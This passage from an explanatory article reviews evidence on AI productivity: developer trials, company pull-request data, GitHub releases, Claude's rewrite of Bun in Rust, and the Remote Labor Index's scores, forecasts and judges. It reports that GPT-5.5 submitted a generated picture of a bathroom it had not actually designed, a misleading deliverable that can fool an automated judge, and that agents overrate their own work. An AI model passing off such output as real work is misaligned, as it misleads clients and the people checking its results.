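The real bias was probably much smaller, since METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 20% speedup using assumptions chosen to favour AI.

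Other problems would have existed even with a perfect sample. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once while working on something else, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Paying more for a shorter and stricter experiment might help. Randomly assigning developers rather than tasks to the AI and no-AI groups would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

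METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, though it can't say by how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor description of later tools, though it remains a sound result for those of early 2025. Repeating the measurement also gets harder as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

### Twice as many code changes

Company records avoid that problem because nobody has to give up AI. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months. Output meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got merged into the company's software per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

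The company reached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Not all of that increase was due to AI, so He and colleagues also compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, which gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times the earlier output. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, and the second of these was statistically indistinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time. AI's share of the doubling is therefore uncertain.

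The evidence suggests that people weren't splitting single changes in two to reach the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the additional pull requests included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. AI also helped far more in newer parts of the software (44% more pull requests) than in parts begun before 2022, where the 12% increase could be chance. That fits the slowdown Becker and colleagues had found on large, old projects.

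The extra code had to go through review, and the number of people reviewing grew only half as fast as the company would have needed to keep up with even a doubling:

| Code review at the company | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
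| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company added AI-written changes to its software as often as other changes of similar size. This result isn't directly comparable with the much worse one from METR's maintainers, because the company's developers could correct the AI's work before and during review, and the review itself had become less demanding. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the code could still turn out to be hard to maintain in three years.

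He and colleagues didn't measure what the added code was worth. They regard their estimates as an upper bound on what an average company could expect, because the company they studied put no limit on AI spending, which reached $856 per developer in April 2026 for one tool alone.

### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at a later stage of the work, finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and estimated the change in activity over the following months. The table adds up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

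| What they counted | Level with AI (1 = without) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

The largest drop starts from lines of code, which were never a good measure of work because AI tends to write wordy code. Among the more meaningful counts, most of the drop comes after a developer has proposed a change. Pull requests rose by about 150%, but releases rose by only 30%. Counting releases can understate progress, since a version with twice as many improvements still counts as one. The totals also add together estimates from different groups of developers, so no developer in the data necessarily experienced the whole increase.

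Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They fitted a simple model to the figures for autocomplete, which only helps people write code. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people work at the same pace in the next, then the next stage's output is multiplied by:

G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The formula's fitted values imply that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Tripling the amount of code (A = 3) raises the next stage's output by 53%. An unlimited amount would raise it by only 59%, and the gain shrinks again at each later stage. The newer agents did better than this model predicts because they do more than write code, and some open pull requests without help. If AI also takes over reviewing and testing, the bottleneck should ease.

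Developers launched 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's app store and the store for Chrome browser extensions also gained new products. But total use of new products didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling.

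The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The share that reached ten therefore fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps would still grow if launches rose by more than half. So AI may have produced somewhat more apps with a small audience without increasing the overall audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have limited attention for new ones. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses.

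### How old the figures are

| Step | Result | AI in the study |
|---|---|---|
| From passing tests to acceptance | Maintainers reject roughly half | Up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) |
| Time saved, first trial | 19% more time | Early 2025 |
| Time saved, second trial | 4% to 18% less time, unreliable | Late 2025 |
| Code changes at one company | Doubled | Up to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
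| From code changes to releases | 150% more becomes 30% more | Tools adopted by December 2025 |
| From releases to use | More apps, no more use | Up to early 2026 |

Multiplying these losses together would not give a valid single figure, because they come from different people, projects and tools. The first two rows are the most out of date. A better model, or a second attempt, can fix faults such as poor style and missing documentation. The last two rows are also at least a model generation behind, but they depend less on how well AI writes code, since a stronger model doesn't give users more time to try new apps.

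### Copying a program that already works

The most impressive software projects of 2026 avoided most of these losses. Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. He estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was testing his employer's model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

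Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three files. Dozens of copies of Claude then translated all 1,448 files, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the change itself and looking for reasons it was wrong. At that point none of the program worked. Claude fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests, until Bun passed its entire test suite.

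Sumner didn't foresee this. A Hacker News commenter, legerdemain, quotes him as writing in early May that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". Within days he decided to keep it. By July the Rust version was running on millions of devices inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as Willison (2026) found by inspecting the program. Bun hadn't yet included it in a regular release.

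Translating a working program is much closer to a bounded task than most software engineering is. Nobody had to decide what the new version of Bun should do, because the old version already did it. Bun's tests make about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could check both versions. A mistake meant using some more computing time and trying again. Sumner could decide for himself whether to accept the result, and he put off part of the question of code quality by planning to tidy the Rust code later. Bun also already had users. New apps have to find them, and much of the gain from AI in the app stores is lost at that stage.

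*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains why AI agents do so much better on such projects than on other work. An agent can write tests, run them, and keep correcting its program until the budget runs out, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. The post's author had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He now estimates that it is about 20 times as long, and thinks that more than 100 times is plausible.

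His own two large software projects each produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code was poor and the agents tended to stop before attempting the harder improvements. He forecast that at the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on tasks of this kind that take people years or decades. He expected it to succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that take people hours or days.

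## Freelance projects: forecasting the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI does freelance work such as designing logos, floor plans and advertisements. Software tests can show an AI agent whether a program works, but no such test exists for this kind of work, so a person has to look at each result and decide whether a client would pay for it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI built and maintain the index.

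*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the 240 projects in the index. Freelancers had already finished most of them when the researchers bought copies. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and include architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each project comes with a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $630.

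An AI agent receives the brief and the files, is told not to ask questions, and hands in finished work. Three judges compare this with the professional's version and vote on whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI passes. To pass, it must match one experienced freelancer, who may be far from the best in the field. But the freelancers chose which past jobs to sell, and they probably picked ones that had gone well.

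The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which is weak evidence that they were reliable because nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every pass and judged a random sample of 50 projects themselves, finding none that the judges had wrongly failed. Finding no errors in a sample of that size is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time, so the first scores could have been a few points too low.

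### What a failed project looks like

One client supplied site photographs, measurements and a scan of an official property plan, and wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layout options, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, shows what three AI models delivered.

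OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it used an image generator, so the picture showed a room that GPT-5.5 had never designed. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client couldn't have used the picture to see the same room from the door, and a builder couldn't have used it to check whether the shower would fit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew the most accurate plan and built the most detailed 3D model of the three, but a client still wouldn't have accepted its work.

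Other failures are harder to spot. Another brief asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a marquise, a long oval with pointed ends. Fable 5's ring looked good at first, but its prongs (the small claws that hold the stone) were too crude and rounded for professional work.

Most failures in 2025 had been much more obvious. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some deliverables had several of these faults. One typical video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

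### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Maintainers |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Maintainers |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Maintainers |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Manus completed six projects, a number calculated from the percentages. Together they were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set, because most of them were cheap. The automation rate counts a $50 job and a $10,000 job equally.

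The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier version of Fable 5's July score, 16.1%, based on the 218 of its 240 projects that the judges had seen when the American government restricted access to the model. That score is consistent with 35 passes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its final score would have been 14.6%. The actual final score of 15.8% is consistent with three passes among those 22.

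Fable 5 led the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, on 23 July 2026, and its score is the newest top score known to come from the maintainers. The 41.3% comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. The same table lists both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

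### Better models, better tools and more money

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the maintainers changed almost everything about how the agents worked:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | One hour by default for some agents | 24 hours |
| Budget per project | Up to $30, with $2.34 spent on average | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | General tools, plus image, speech and video generators | Over 30 professional applications |
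| Second agent to criticise the work | No | Yes |

The maintainers added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the money runs out. A bigger budget helps partly by paying for more rounds of criticism, so the effects of the budget and the critic are not simply additive. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful, but did not report how much each change contributed to the overall gain.

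Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 worked in the same kind of setup in July, and Fable 5 passed 38 projects to Opus 4.8's 20. Fable 5's dollar budget was three times as large, but its price per unit of text was also higher, so the better model probably accounts for most of the 18 extra passes. The other ten passes gained since early 2026, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, could have come from the model, the tools, the critic or the budget. Running Opus 4.6 in the new setup, and Fable 5 without the critic, would show how much each contributed.

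Forecasters should consider where a gain comes from, because some sources are easier to repeat than others. Companies release better models several times a year, but the maintainers can add a critic only once, and they can't keep tripling the budget when the median project costs $200. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project, each project that passed would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), well above the average freelancer's price. The maintainers' measure of cost savings leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if clients knew in advance which projects the AI would complete.

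### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* is a prediction market that took its question from AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2026. On 7 February 2026, when the best published score was below 5%, traders gave these probabilities for the best score by 31 December:

| Best score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
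| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The median forecast was about 30%, which is about 14 points above the maintainers' July score and 11 points below Anthropic's November score. The market had only 20 traders, who were betting play money.

The resolution rule uses the highest score in an official release by Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety. An announcement by Anthropic doesn't count, so without a newer official score the answer would be 15.8%. The maintainers may publish their own result for Fable 5.2 before the deadline. If they evaluate it afterwards, Eli Lifland, who has the final say, may still include it. Their result could also differ from 41.3%. Four fewer passes would lower it to 39.6%, which is in a different range.

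The market had nine ranges, because it split the last row of that table into four. Treating each range as a separate yes-or-no event and averaging the nine squared errors gives these Brier scores:

| Official best score | Traders | Equal chance for every range |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 0.084 | 0.099 |
| 39.6% | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| 41.3% | 0.104 | 0.099 |

The traders' forecast beats that of someone who knew nothing about AI in the first two cases and narrowly loses to it in the third. Whether the forecast looks informed could therefore depend on which organisation's figures count.

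The AI's computing must also cost no more than the wages of people doing equally well. To apply this condition, the person resolving the question ranks the projects by price and takes the cheapest share equal to the AI's success rate. The allowance for each of those projects is what people charged for it, and the allowance for every other project is the highest price within that share. An AI that passes 15.8% of the projects may therefore spend no more per project, on average, than the price 15.8% of the way up the list.

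If project prices follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of expensive projects, with the published mean and median, the limit is about $44 per project. Fable 5's average spending may well have exceeded that, because its budget was set at $150 after $50 was judged likely to cut too many projects short. A strict reading could therefore disqualify the July score, even though the maintainers published it. The limit rises with a model's score, reaching about $143 at 41.3%.

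### What a trend line would have given

A "no change" forecast made in February would have put the score below 10%, which was wrong by July. Extending the trend in the odds (projects passed divided by projects failed) does better, taking four months between the first two scores and ten more to the end of the year:

Odds in October 2025 = 6 ÷ 234 = 0.026

Odds in early 2026 = 10 ÷ 230 = 0.043, or 1.7 times higher in four months

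Odds in December 2026 = 0.043 × 1.7^(10/4) = 0.16, or a score of about 14%

That forecast is close to the July score and far below the November one. It is also fragile, because it depends on a difference of four projects. With eight passes in early 2026 instead of ten, it would have been 7%, and with twelve, 24%. The traders' wide spread was sensible given so little evidence.

By July a forecaster could predict November's result much more accurately. The odds had risen about 4.3-fold in five months, and the same pace for four more months gives 38% for November, close to Anthropic's 41.3%. But part of that rise came from the new setup, so there was no strong reason to expect the pace to last.

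Mazeika and colleagues also used a measure that could detect progress even when nearly every project failed. Judges compared the work of two AI agents and chose the one closer to what a client would accept. The researchers used these choices to calculate ratings like those of chess players, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. Manus had 509 and the weakest agent 411. Newer models generally rated higher, but a forecaster who looked only at the automation rate would have missed this progress, because the best rate was still only 2.5%.

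### Long projects were not harder

Opus 4.6 passed 4.17% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but a forecaster using METR's time horizons might have expected it to pass about half. METR had estimated that the model could finish half of the software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and the median project in the index takes a professional 11.5 hours.

Software tasks are a poor guide to video and architecture. More seriously, a time horizon makes sense only if success falls as tasks get longer. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly for longer projects. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Yet they finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

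Fitting METR's curve gives absurd results when success barely falls with project length. Suppose a model passes 15.8% of projects at the median length. If success fell with length as steeply as it did for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, the model's 50% horizon would be about 41 minutes. If the slope were a tenth of that or less, as in this case, the horizon would be less than a millisecond. Neither figure would help predict which freelance projects AI will complete next. A forecaster would do better to sort the projects by the kind of work and the software they need.

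### When an AI does the judging

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. This was an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted how strict it was until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with the 3.3% that people had passed. They then tried it on two newer models:

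| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 projects (6.25%) | 43 projects (17.9%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 projects (8.33%) | 45 projects (18.8%) |

The automated judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, but people passed only 15, so at least 28 of the judge's passes must have been wrong. It still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It could therefore help a company decide which of two models is better, but not how much freelance work either one can do.

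The researchers attribute the AI judge's errors to weak computer skills. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shapes. An AI that struggles to use the program will probably look at the picture instead. Adjusting the judge on earlier models' work couldn't prevent this, because that work seldom looked good enough to deceive it. A forecast about the index should specify human judges, because a change of judge could double the score.

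### Why models did so much better on GDPval

In autumn 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. Within weeks, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. Someone who saw only one of these results could have concluded that AI was about to match professionals (from GDPval) or that it was decades away (from the index).

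The kind of work accounts for much of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Most of the output is documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. Projects in the index involve many more file types, including 3D models, technical drawings, audio and video, and the AI has to check its work by looking or listening.

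The maintainers also widened the gap by leaving out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. If writing projects had made up a tenth of the total and AI could do 80% of those projects (both numbers are invented), including them would have raised the first score from 2.5% to about 10%.

Projects in the index take people more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier benchmarks, but length may not be the main reason they are hard for AI, because within the index longer projects were no harder. The number of parts in a project may matter more. A GDPval task usually requires one closely specified product, while a freelance project may require a plan, a 3D model and several pictures that all show the same room. Both tests supply the request and the necessary files, so neither tests whether the AI could have worked out what the client wanted.

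Scoring probably contributes too. GDPval's experts chose the better of two unlabelled pieces of work, so a flawed AI report could win against a worse human one. The index's judges know which version is the professional's, which may make them harsher on the AI's. They must also stop and fail a project as soon as they find a flaw that makes it unusable, but they must forgive small faults like those in the professional's version.

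OpenAI's automated grader had the same weakness, though to a lesser degree. It agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI doesn't treat it as a full substitute for them.

By November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was close to the best GDPval score from a year earlier. The two percentages measure different things, but the comparison shows how quickly the 2.5% figure became outdated as a measure of what AI could do.

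### What a perfect score would leave out

An AI that passed all 240 projects would still have done only part of a freelancer's job. Freelancers also have to find clients, persuade them and agree on a price. They have to settle what the client wants too, but for the index much of that work was done before the AI began, because the professional who had done the job supplied the brief and the researchers followed up on anything missing.

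The index gives the AI a single attempt, whereas clients usually comment on a draft and ask for changes. The index may therefore underrate the AI, which could fix many faults once someone pointed them out. METR made the same point about AI code that maintainers had rejected. But each round of changes takes the client's time, and an AI that can't follow a vague comment such as "make it feel warmer" may never finish.

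Someone also has to answer for mistakes. If a floor plan is ten centimetres out and a new kitchen doesn't fit, the client can demand a correction or a refund from the freelancer. Anyone who sells an AI's plan under their own name takes on that risk and has to check the measurements. In 2025, when most failures were obvious, the index's judges took only 11 minutes per comparison on average. Mazeika and colleagues expect checking to take longer as the work improves.

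The maintainers also left out whole categories of work, including tutoring, project management and anything that takes months to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. Results from an ordinary workplace suggest such gaps matter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

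In a September 2026 survey, PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45% of digital freelancers had more work than a year earlier and 15% had less. About 37% had clients who asked them to fix or finish AI output, and 29% had clients who wanted a lower price because AI could do the work more cheaply. These figures come from only 144 people, according to PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026). All of them had earned money through a platform in the past year, so the figures exclude anyone who had quit before then.

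In the same survey, about 58% of consumers who had needed digital or creative work had used AI to do it themselves, and 19% had paid or hired someone. Some of the AI users would probably never have hired a freelancer. But a person who wants a poster for a street party may be happy with one that the index's judges would fail, if it costs almost nothing. Freelancers can lose that kind of work long before AI matches their quality, and the automation rate would not show the loss.
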